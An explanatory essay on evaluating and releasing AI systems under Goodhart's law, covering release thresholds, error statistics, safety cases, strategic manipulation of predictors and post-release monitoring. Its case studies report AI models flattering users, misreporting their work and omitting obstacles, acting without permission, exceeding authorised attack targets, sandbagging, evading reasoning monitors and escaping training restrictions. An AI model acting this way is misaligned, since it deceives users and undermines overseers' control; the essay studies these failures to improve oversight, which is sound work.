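Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and that they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. Their study gives stronger evidence that the agents could do the engineering than it gives about research ability in general, but it does show that agents can succeed at the engineering and still leave much of the work undone.

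### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

METR's comparison of tests and maintainers ends with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and coding models have improved a lot since then. The closest recent evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark that tries to build maintainers' judgement into the grader. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped to write 150 tasks and set the conditions for merging a solution to each one. Lu, Pan and colleagues work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent and so has a commercial interest in how customers judge such products.

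A repair gets zero if it fails any condition that a maintainer would insist on. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the weighted criteria it meets. One check runs the model's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail. One task asks for a single new function to handle all of a program's warnings. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The output looks the same today, but if somebody later made the function write to a different place, only the first line of these warnings would go there. This repair would pass an ordinary test, but it fails the maintainer's conditions.

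In June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. By October 5, LLM Reference listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% on a 100-task set from a newer version of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that this version also gives zero to runs that looked up solutions unfairly, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Since a failed attempt scores zero and no attempt can score above 100%, Opus 5.5 must have met all the essential conditions in at least 54.6% of its attempts.

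The newer models therefore seem to write more mergeable code, and METR's finding that half of the passing PRs were unacceptable may well be out of date. But FrontierCode doesn't measure the gap between passing tests and being mergeable, because it gives no separate score for passing ordinary tests on the same tasks. It also relies partly on language models to judge code quality, and companies can now try to raise their models' scores on it. To find out whether the gap has narrowed, researchers would have to give maintainers a new set of PRs that had passed the tests, including some by humans, and compare the verdicts again.

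## Deciding whether to release

A developer who knows a model's score, and roughly how well such scores predict performance in real work, still has to decide whether to release it. Because a benchmark ranks models in general, the developer also has to consider how this particular model will be used and what harm its mistakes could do in that use. To illustrate the steps, suppose the support company from the earlier examples has a new version of its assistant.

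### Minimum levels and single failures

The company first checks the new version against the minimum levels it set before testing, and holds it back if it misses any of them, however well it does on the rest. The company also has to allow for sampling error. Suppose it requires 85% of answers to be correct, and the new version gets 87% on 400 test cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 90%, so the true rate could be below 85%. With the same score on 1,600 cases, the interval would begin just above 85%, and the company could accept the result.

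Next, somebody reads the 52 failures among the 400 cases, which one person can do in a day. Perhaps 30 are confusing answers, 12 are easy cases that the assistant handed to an employee, and eight are false fails. In the other two, the assistant showed a customer somebody else's home address. These two cases lower the score by only half a percentage point, but they are enough to stop the release. Reading them may also reveal the cause. If both customers had mistyped an order number, the company knows what to repair and test again.

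### Weighing errors by severity

A leaked address and a clumsy sentence each count as one error in an accuracy score. Suppose the company compares two models over 10,000 uses. Model A is right 92% of the time, and 5% of its errors are severe. Model B is right 90% of the time, and 0.5% of its errors are severe. The company rates the harm of an ordinary error at 1 and the harm of a severe one at 1,000.

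| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 9,200 | 9,000 |
| Ordinary errors | 760 | 995 |
| Severe errors | 40 | 5 |
| Total cost | 40,760 | 5,995 |

Model A is more accurate, but its errors cost almost seven times as much. The figure of 1,000 is a guess, though the choice between the models hardly depends on it. If a severe error costs *s* times as much as an ordinary one, the totals are equal when

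40*s* + 760 = 5*s* + 995,

which gives *s* ≈ 6.7. Anyone who thinks that leaking an address is at least seven times as bad as a clumsy answer should prefer B. The table leaves out the value of A's 200 extra correct answers, but each of them would have to be worth about 174 ordinary errors to make up the difference.

A small test could easily miss A's severe errors. They make up only 0.4% of its answers, so a test of 100 cases would include none of them about two times in three, and A would look like the better model.

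The total cost is itself a metric, and people can lower it by relabeling severe errors as ordinary. If A's developers persuaded the company to relabel 35 of A's 40 severe errors, A's cost would fall to 5,795, slightly below B's. Whoever judges severity should therefore have no stake in the result and shouldn't know which model made each error.

An average can also hide a group of users for whom the product barely works. Suppose 5% of customers write in a language other than English. If the assistant is right 94% of the time in English and 54% of the time in other languages, its overall accuracy is still 92%. The company needs to report the assistant's accuracy for each group and collect extra cases from small groups. A random test of 1,000 cases would contain only about 50 from these customers, too few to measure their accuracy to within ten points.

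### What a clean test run establishes

The company should draw the test cases from the work the assistant will do, such as last month's customer requests, and keep them from anyone who trains the model. Public benchmarks may have leaked into the training data, and they were designed for other purposes.

Suppose the new version completes 1,000 such cases without a severe failure. If the true rate of severe failures is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result doesn't rule out, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

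(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Cases without a severe failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | about 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | about 1 in a million | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But a model that makes severe errors can easily get through a test without making one. Model B in the last example makes a severe error in 0.05% of uses, so it would complete 1,000 cases without one about 61% of the time. At a million uses a day, it would make about 500 severe errors a day.

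The limit also holds only if the grader detects every severe failure. If it detects only half, the limit for 1,000 cases doubles to 0.6%. For the customers who don't write in English, 50 clean cases are consistent with a severe failure rate of nearly 6%.

Teams often invalidate the calculation by fixing the failures and rerunning the same cases. Suppose the first run of 1,000 cases contains one severe failure, which puts the limit at about 0.47%. If the team repairs that fault and the rerun has no failures, the limit doesn't fall to 0.3%, because the team has adjusted the assistant to those cases. It needs 1,000 new ones. The formula also doesn't cover people who try to make the assistant fail, since they choose their requests for that purpose. Developers test for this with *red teaming*, in which testers attack the system.

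### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days, even though it had test scores, a user trial and expert reviewers before the release. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, so it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

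A ChatGPT update combines many small changes to training, which OpenAI tests separately. This update changed the use of memory, added fresher data, and introduced a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

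A modest shift in weight from the main signal to users' ratings can make training reinforce flattery. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 10 on the main signal and 4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 8 and 9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the honest answer wins by 8.8 to 8.2. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 8.4 to 7.6.

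Before launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, including those for behaviour. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The people who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. It had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and some researchers were studying related problems.

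OpenAI's experts also spent time talking to the model, in what the company informally calls a "vibe check". None explicitly reported sycophancy. Some worried more about a change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh these vague objections against good test results. It launched the model because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it now says was wrong.

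The A/B test results were less independent of training than they looked, because the test counted the same kind of thumbs-up rating that training had rewarded. The model was likely to do well whether its answers had become more useful or only more pleasing. Users also gave their ratings too early to reflect some of the harm. A user told that a rash plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up at once and regret the plan a month later. In its first account, OpenAI blamed the error on too much attention to short-term feedback.

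The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted the company's published rules for its models. Those rules, the Model Spec, have a section against sycophancy. OpenAI had written down the right goal, but none of its release tests measured whether the update met it.

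After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds to block a launch, even if its only evidence was indirect measures or expert impressions and the A/B results looked good. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback.

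Whether OpenAI should have listened to its testers depends partly on how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, which OpenAI doesn't report. Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious fault, and that testers object to 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. Only about one objection in six would then concern a faulty update, so a company that cancelled every release its testers objected to would mostly be cancelling good ones.

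But a reviewer could have the power to pause a launch without making the final decision. An objection could delay the release until somebody has turned it into a test. In this case, the testers could have given the old and new versions 200 messages from people with bad plans or false beliefs, and counted how often each version agreed. That might have taken a few days, and the delay would have been worthwhile even if testing found no problem for five objections in six.

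### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. It had planned to release the model in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Jain gave two reasons to the Wall Street Journal, whose report thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools when doing so might be unsafe.

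Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also reports that the model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Persistence and unauthorised actions may be hard to separate, because a model that never stops to ask permission will finish more tasks. Some of the behaviour that made the model fail the alignment tests could therefore have raised its score on ordinary tests, and an average of the alignment and ordinary scores might well have gone up.

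OpenAI's choice was easier than it had been with GPT-4o, because this time it had tests for the behaviour and the model did badly on them. OpenAI also had less reason to hurry, since GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, saying the model wouldn't have been good for users.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company presents it as its most capable model for complex professional work. According to the passages of OpenAI's safety report that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, it showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some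 tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

GPT-6.2's omission of obstacles is uncomfortably similar to one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, which doesn't show how much it improved on the withheld version. The fault may have become much milder, or OpenAI may have decided that a fault of this size was acceptable given everything else.

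Repeated attempts also make a pass weaker evidence, as with the private versions on Chatbot Arena. If a seriously faulty version has a 10% chance of passing the alignment tests by luck, the chance that at least one of three such versions passes is 27%. The company can guard against this by using new tests for each attempt and finding out why the earlier version failed. Knowing the cause is especially useful for GPT-6.1 because OpenAI said it hoped to train future models from the same base.

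In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before the public can use it. The first review matters because a model can do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation that July.

### When a high score is a reason to restrict release

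A high score can count against release when the test measures an ability that could do serious harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for such abilities. A model reaches *High* if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches *Critical* if it could open up entirely new routes, and OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development.

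In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for GPT-6 Astra, and tightened security around the model without waiting for a final answer. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. At launch, OpenAI also reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

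These results led OpenAI to release different versions to different people. Only a small group of testers received the full cyber functions. According to Fortune (2026), the group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and OpenAI plans to widen access as it learns how the model performs with these testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards in the general version may block legitimate work by mistake.

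The cyber rating describes what the model can do, and OpenAI measured separately what it tends to do. One new test measured how often models given a difficult or impossible task went beyond the target they had permission to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Even with no violations in 100 runs, a true rate of 3% would still be possible. The result may also not extend to other situations. Mint reports that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through a software supplier.

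When a high score brings restrictions, a developer has a reason to prefer a low one. To get one, it could use weak prompts, allow too little time or stop testing early. The model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra could sandbag undetected in tests where researchers pushed it to evade their monitors.

GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results show that a low score can be hard to interpret. The model scored slightly worse than GPT-6 on OpenAI's own tests for the High level, but one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and deliberately did worse. That would fit the results, but a simpler possible explanation is that the two sets of tests measured different skills.

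OpenAI handled this uncertainty sensibly in its cyber rating. It acted when it couldn't rule out the Critical level, which made the developer responsible for showing that the ability was absent. Under this approach, the developer doesn't automatically relax the safeguards when a model gets a low score.

### Safety cases

By this stage the developer has scores, expert opinions, safeguards and a plan for limited access, but no formula combines them into a decision. One way to combine them is a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

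The support company might claim that its assistant is safe enough to handle refunds of up to £200. It could support the claim like this:

- The assistant completed 3,000 fresh refund requests without a severe failure, so the true rate is probably below 0.1%.
- The payment system blocks any refund above £200, whatever the assistant tries to do.
- Staff can turn the assistant off within ten minutes, as they showed in a drill.

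With 20,000 refund requests a day, up to 20 could go badly wrong, and the company would lose at most £4,000 a day in mistaken payments. Writing the argument out this way makes it easy to challenge. A reviewer could ask whether the 3,000 requests included any from fraudsters, or point out that the £200 limit doesn't protect a customer who never receives the refund the assistant promised. The argument also covers only refunds, so the company would need another one to let the assistant close accounts.

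In late September 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies write a safety case before each major round of reinforcement learning on advanced models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the plan in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The case would be reviewed by several senior managers, such as a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and for any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert within a set time, the run would stop automatically.

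A recent failure shows why the stop is automatic. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train offline got around its restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours.

A safety case can become a target like any other condition for release. The people who write it want approval, so they have a reason to choose favourable evidence and to phrase the claims to fit it. If reviewers send a case back, they may learn which wording satisfies the reviewers without making the system safer. A manager who loses a bonus in a performance review because of an incident will take more care, but may also be slower to call something an incident. A tired engineer can bypass even the automatic stop by acknowledging an alert without reading it.

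Separate vetoes give some protection. If three reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a fault, and they miss faults independently, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if they all read the same document and that document leaves out the fault, they will all miss it. The reviewers in OpenAI's plan also work for the company that wants to train the model. At least one of them should be able to run new tests, and at least one should have nothing to gain from approval. thezvi isn't sure the plan would be enough, but thinks carrying it out in full would vastly improve on current practice.

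A simpler condition is easier to check but also easier to get round. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December, describes a further OpenAI proposal for shared limits on how capable AI systems may become. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass a limit. OpenAI suggests defining the limits mainly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If L is the average loss per piece of text, then

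perplexity = e^L,

so a loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, and better prediction gives a lower figure.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore keep its model's perplexity just within the limit and make the model much more capable by training it to reason. OpenAI would use other tests alongside perplexity, and the limit would work only as well as those tests. Outsiders also can't verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

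### Releasing in stages, and what only release can teach

The last step is to release in stages. The company might give the new assistant 1% of its requests for a week, then 10%, then all of them. Before each stage, it should write down which results would make it stop and practise restoring the old version. If the service handles a million requests a day and 0.3% of answers are severe failures, a full release would cause 3,000 severe failures a day, while a 1% stage would cause 30, which is enough to notice on the first day.

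Some developers would go further and argue for releasing early, because they can learn things from limited use that they can't learn from any test. The GPT-4o episode partly supports this argument. OpenAI's tests and trial missed the model's sycophancy, which emerged during a weekend of wide use. OpenAI concludes that its evaluations won't catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems. The medical trial described earlier also supports the argument, because results from exam questions and simulated patients didn't predict what real people would do with a model's advice.

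Delaying a release can also do harm. Suppose the company's current system makes 20 severe errors in every 10,000 requests and the new assistant would make five. At 10,000 requests a day, another month of testing would expose customers to 450 severe errors that the new assistant would have avoided. The company should compare the assistant with what people use now, because no perfect assistant is available.

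The argument is strongest when failures appear quickly and the developer can undo them, as with a wrong answer about opening hours. Harm from bad advice about a medicine may appear slowly and be irreversible. The stage also has to be large enough for the failure to occur. At 10,000 requests a day, a failure that happens once in a million requests would take 100 days to appear on average, so a week at 1% of traffic would almost certainly miss it. If that failure could kill someone, a week without problems doesn't justify expanding the release.

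The developer must also look for the right problems during a limited release. OpenAI's A/B test was already a limited release, but it recorded mostly whether people liked the answers, so OpenAI drew the wrong conclusion. Volunteer testers may also mislead a developer, because they probably know more about a chatbot's faults than the average user does and may be less easily flattered.

Who bears the risk also matters. An employee who tries an unfinished coding assistant has agreed to put up with its mistakes, but the assistant could also attack a server whose owner never agreed to that risk. OpenAI could still learn from use of GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions by starting with organisations that defend networks, but it had to restrict access and put safeguards in place first.

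Finally, the developer needs to be able to withdraw the model. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day because the model ran on computers it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the parameter values that make it work, can still learn about faults from users, but it can't take back the copies that people have downloaded.

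## After release: when people and data respond to the system

A limited release can reveal faults that tests missed, but it can't show how people will behave once everyone knows how the system makes decisions. This problem is the closest to Goodhart's original case, in which banks and borrowers changed their behavior once the new regime began.

### A lender and a cheap signal

Suppose a lender finds in its records that 95% of past applicants with at least £500 in the bank repaid, compared with 75% of the rest. The two groups were the same size. The lender decides to approve anyone who has at least £500 on the day they apply. It checks the rule on held-out records and again finds a repayment rate of 95%.

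Applicants then learn about the rule. Someone without £500 can borrow it from a friend for a day. This costs them about £10 in trouble, and being approved for the loan is worth £100 to them. Suppose 400 of the 500 people who lack the money do this.

| Out of 1,000 applicants | Before they know the rule | After |
|---|---|---|
| Have £500 on the day | 500 | 900 |
| Of these, repay | 475 | 775 |
| Repayment rate of those approved | 95% | 86% |
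| Repayment rate of all applicants | 85% | 85% |

Defaults among approved borrowers rise from 5% to 14%, although no applicant has become less likely to repay. If the other 100 also borrowed the money, the rule would do no better than approving everybody.

A larger held-out set wouldn't have revealed the problem, because everyone in it applied before the rule existed. A small pilot wouldn't have revealed it either. If the lender applies the rule to a random 1% of applicants, borrowing the £500 costs £10 for an expected gain of £1, so hardly anyone does it. Borrowing becomes worthwhile only when the rule covers more than 10% of applicants.

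### Strategic classification and performative prediction

*Strategic classification* is the problem of sorting people into classes when they can change their features in response to the rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2015) describes it as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule, and a Contestant, who changes their features if acceptance is worth more than the cost of the change. The Jury wants the rule that will be most accurate after the Contestant has responded. Even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard for arbitrary costs, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for large problems. The paper gives a method that comes close for one natural class of costs.

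Raising the cutoff to counter inflated scores can harm honest people. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which everyone with a score of 50 or more is qualified. If the decision-maker raises the cutoff to 52 to keep out unqualified people who would inflate their scores, qualified people with scores of 50 and 51 have to inflate theirs too.

*Performative prediction*, a term from a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues, covers any case in which using a model changes the data the model later receives. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as a special case. The data can change even if nobody is trying to game the model. For example, a recommender can change what its users like without their noticing.

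If θ stands for the model's parameters, a test on a fixed dataset T measures

average loss of θ on T,

but the loss in use is

average loss of θ on D(θ),

where D(θ) is the data that people produce when the developer deploys θ. Changing θ changes how the model treats each case and also which cases it receives. Maier and colleagues compare this to searching a landscape for its lowest point while the search itself moves the hills.

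### Fitting the rule to manipulated data

In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Goodhart himself and the economist Christopher Hennessy propose fitting a rule to the data as people would manipulate it. The statistician starts with clean records from people who never faced the rule. For each candidate rule, she works out how far each person would have changed each input under that rule, and changes the records to match. She then chooses the candidate that predicts best from the records altered for it.

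Suppose the clean records give a score of 50 + 4*x*, where *x* is an applicant's savings in hundreds of pounds. Inflating *x* by *a* adds 4*a* points to the score, but the trouble is as bad for the applicant as losing *a*² points. Applicants do best with *a* = 2, so everyone's score comes out 8 points too high. The lender can correct this completely by starting from 42 instead of 50.

The predictions are then as good as they were on clean data, but every applicant has put in 4 points' worth of effort to get the score they would have had anyway. An applicant who stopped while the others continued would get a score 8 points too low. Hennessy and Goodhart show that the lender can halve this wasted effort by averaging two equally good models that use different features. Each feature then has half the weight, so applicants put a quarter as much effort into changing each one.

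The right correction depends on the cost of manipulation. If the cost is *a*²/*x*, so that people with larger savings can inflate them more easily, the lender has to reduce the weight on savings from 4 to 2. With a weight of 2, each applicant doubles their reported savings, so savings contribute 2 × 2*x* to the score, which equals the original 4*x*.

Testing on its own records won't show the lender that it needs a correction. According to the repository abstract of *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, standard cross-validation, which holds back different parts of the training data in turn, fails to detect the bias.

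In these examples the lender knows how hard it is for applicants to inflate their savings, and it is equally hard for everybody. If some applicants can do it more easily than others, a single correction leaves those applicants with an undeserved advantage. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik conclude that a decision-maker should commit to relying less on data that people can manipulate. The data then stay more informative, because people gain less by changing them. The commitment matters because a lender who sees more informative data will be tempted to give them more weight again.

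Giving a manipulable feature more weight can also be the right response. *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* (Gamba and Hennesy, 2024) studies borrowers who either inflate a feature by a fixed amount or leave it alone. If the feature's true value predicts repayment strongly enough, the lender may do best to increase its weight until every borrower inflates it. The lender can then subtract the fixed amount from every reported value. A lender therefore needs to know how people would manipulate a feature before deciding whether to give it more weight or less.

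### An experiment in Kenya

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) measured these costs with 1,557 people in Kenya. The researchers built a phone app modelled on local apps that decide whether to give applicants a loan based on how they use their phones. The app recorded patterns of calls and texts but not their content. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the researchers paid participants according to what the app inferred about them.

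In some weeks participants had no reason to change their behaviour, so the researchers could record what they normally did. In other weeks, the researchers offered randomly chosen participants money to change one behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent. Participants changed their texting more readily than their calling, and outgoing messages and calls more readily than incoming ones.

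In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a standard rule or a robust one, which was fitted to allow for the manipulation they predicted from the earlier weeks. They also varied whether participants could see the rule. The standard income rule rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts. The robust rule cut the penalty on texts by almost three-quarters, because people could easily send fewer of them.

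The table gives the typical error in the weekly payment (the root mean square), combining the results for income, an intelligence test and phone activity.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants couldn't see the rule | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Participants could see the rule | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Revealing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. When participants could see both rules, the robust rule's error was 13% lower than the standard rule's. This was 8% higher than the standard rule's error when kept secret, so in this setting the robust rule avoided most of the increase in error from disclosure.

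The size of the benefit is uncertain. The rules were poor predictors, since phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income. Participants who saw the income rule made about 12 more calls a week, but the standard error was 9, so even that change could be due to chance. The robust rule also had a slight advantage when the rules were secret, so about a third of its overall advantage may come from using smaller weights in general, as Björkegren and colleagues suggest.

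Few companies could run such an experiment before every release. A cheaper option is to ask people who know the users. The researchers asked 177 people, including academics and local research staff, to predict how participants would respond to the payments. The costs implied by their predictions correlated with the measured costs at 0.75 but were generally too low.

### Why retraining may not catch up

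Many companies keep their rules secret and retrain the model when its predictions get worse. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case chosen to show how this can fail, in which the most predictive behaviour is also the easiest to change.

| Rule | Squared error once people respond |
|---|---|
| Fitted to clean data | 3,961 |
| Retrained once | 626 |
| Retrained twice | 8.4 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 2.0 |
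| Fitted to anticipated manipulation | 1.9 |

Each retraining in the simulation used all the data collected so far. When retraining used only the latest data instead, the rule never settled. The same could happen to the lender's rule. Once every applicant has £500, the balance no longer predicts repayment, so retraining drops the rule. Applicants then stop borrowing from friends, the balance predicts repayment again, and the next retraining brings the rule back.

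In the simulation, the retrainer also had immediate data on how people responded, whereas a real lender might wait a year to see which borrowers default. A secret rule can also appear to work until it leaks.

### A recommender that changes its users

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender that shapes what its user likes. Each recommended item is a number *x*, and the user's own taste, θ, is 0.2. After *t* items, the user's current taste is

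θₜ = (αθ + x₁ + … + xₜ) / (α + *t*),

an average of their own taste and everything they have seen. The smaller α is, the faster their taste shifts. After each item, the user reports whether they wanted a higher or a lower number, and the recommender moves in that direction by ω/*t*. The developer chooses ω to maximise satisfaction over 100 items, which is high when the items are close to the user's current taste.

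The developer's test assumes α is 50, when it is really 5, so it underestimates how easily the user's taste shifts. Across 100,000 values of ω, the test score and the true score have a correlation of 0.8, which many developers would find reassuring. But the value of ω with the best test score, 61,099, has a true score of only 986, while the best available true score is 56,539.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that this isn't compelling evidence about real systems. The scoring formula also exaggerates the effect. A single perfect match can earn 100,000 points, more than the winner's total, so missing by a tiny amount sharply lowers the score. The true score measures satisfaction according to the taste the user ends up with, so it doesn't penalise the recommender for changing that taste.

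El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider tests on a fixed dataset very insufficient for systems that alter their surroundings, a conclusion that doesn't depend on those numbers. A fixed dataset contains the same users whatever the recommender does, so it can't show changes that the recommender causes, even if the recommender never learns from new data. Relying on a fixed test is much safer for a system that reads handwritten postcodes, since people are unlikely to change their handwriting because of it.

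A chat system that learns from its users' ratings can change its data in a similar way. The GPT-4o update showed that ratings can reward flattery, and after release the ratings also depend on which users stay. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 users approve of 80% of answers and the other 300 approve of 50%, for an average of 71%. If an update drives away those 300 users, the average rises to 80% even though no answer has improved. The company should compare ratings from the same users before and after an update, and count the users who left.

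### Monitoring, retiring metrics and rolling back

Suppose the support company's new assistant gives an immediate refund to anyone who reports a broken parcel, because 95% of such reports used to be true. Before release, the company should write down the figures it expects in use, such as 87% correct answers and broken-parcel reports in 3% of requests.

The timing of a difference helps to explain it. If only 80% of answers are correct on the first day, the test cases were probably unlike real requests. If reports of broken parcels rise from 3% to 9% over two months, customers may have learned that reporting damage gets them a refund. A careless courier could cause the same rise, so the company should ask a random sample of these customers to return the parcel.

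Changes in the inputs often appear before changes in the results. The lender could see the share of applicants with £500 rise from 50% to 90% within weeks, long before the first extra default. It should also approve a few randomly chosen applicants who don't have £500. Otherwise it will never learn whether they would have repaid, so it can't tell whether the rule still separates good borrowers from bad ones.

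Experts should keep reviewing a fresh sample of real cases, which also lets the company remeasure the grader's false-pass rate. The earlier 43% came from only 70 transcripts that experts rejected, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points. A rise to 50% could easily go unnoticed. The company can combine several months of reviews, or have experts read extra transcripts from customers who came back with the same problem and report those results separately.

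Some metrics will stop being useful for choosing between versions. If two versions score 98% and 99% on 400 cases, they differ by four failures, which could easily be chance. The company should write harder cases, preferably from recent failures, and run the old and new tests together for a while to compare their results. The old test can stay as a minimum requirement, because a fall to 90% would still reveal a regression. A metric also needs replacing if its scores still vary but experts no longer prefer the higher-scoring outputs.

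Finally, the company has to decide in advance how many severe errors will trigger a rollback. Lowering that number makes a rollback faster but causes more false alarms. Suppose the company expects five severe errors a day, occurring independently.

| Roll back at | False alarms | Chance of reacting on the first day if the rate triples |
|---|---|---|
| 11 errors in a day | about 5 a year | 88% |
| 15 errors in a day | about 1 in 12 years | 53% |

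The lower trigger makes sense if restoring the old version is cheap and the errors are serious.

Rolling back the software does not reverse changes in people's behaviour. Customers who have learned that reporting a broken parcel brings a refund will keep trying it, and a recommender's previous version would serve users whose tastes have already shifted. The company's plan therefore also needs to address what people have learned, for example by having staff check every broken-parcel report until the number of reports falls.
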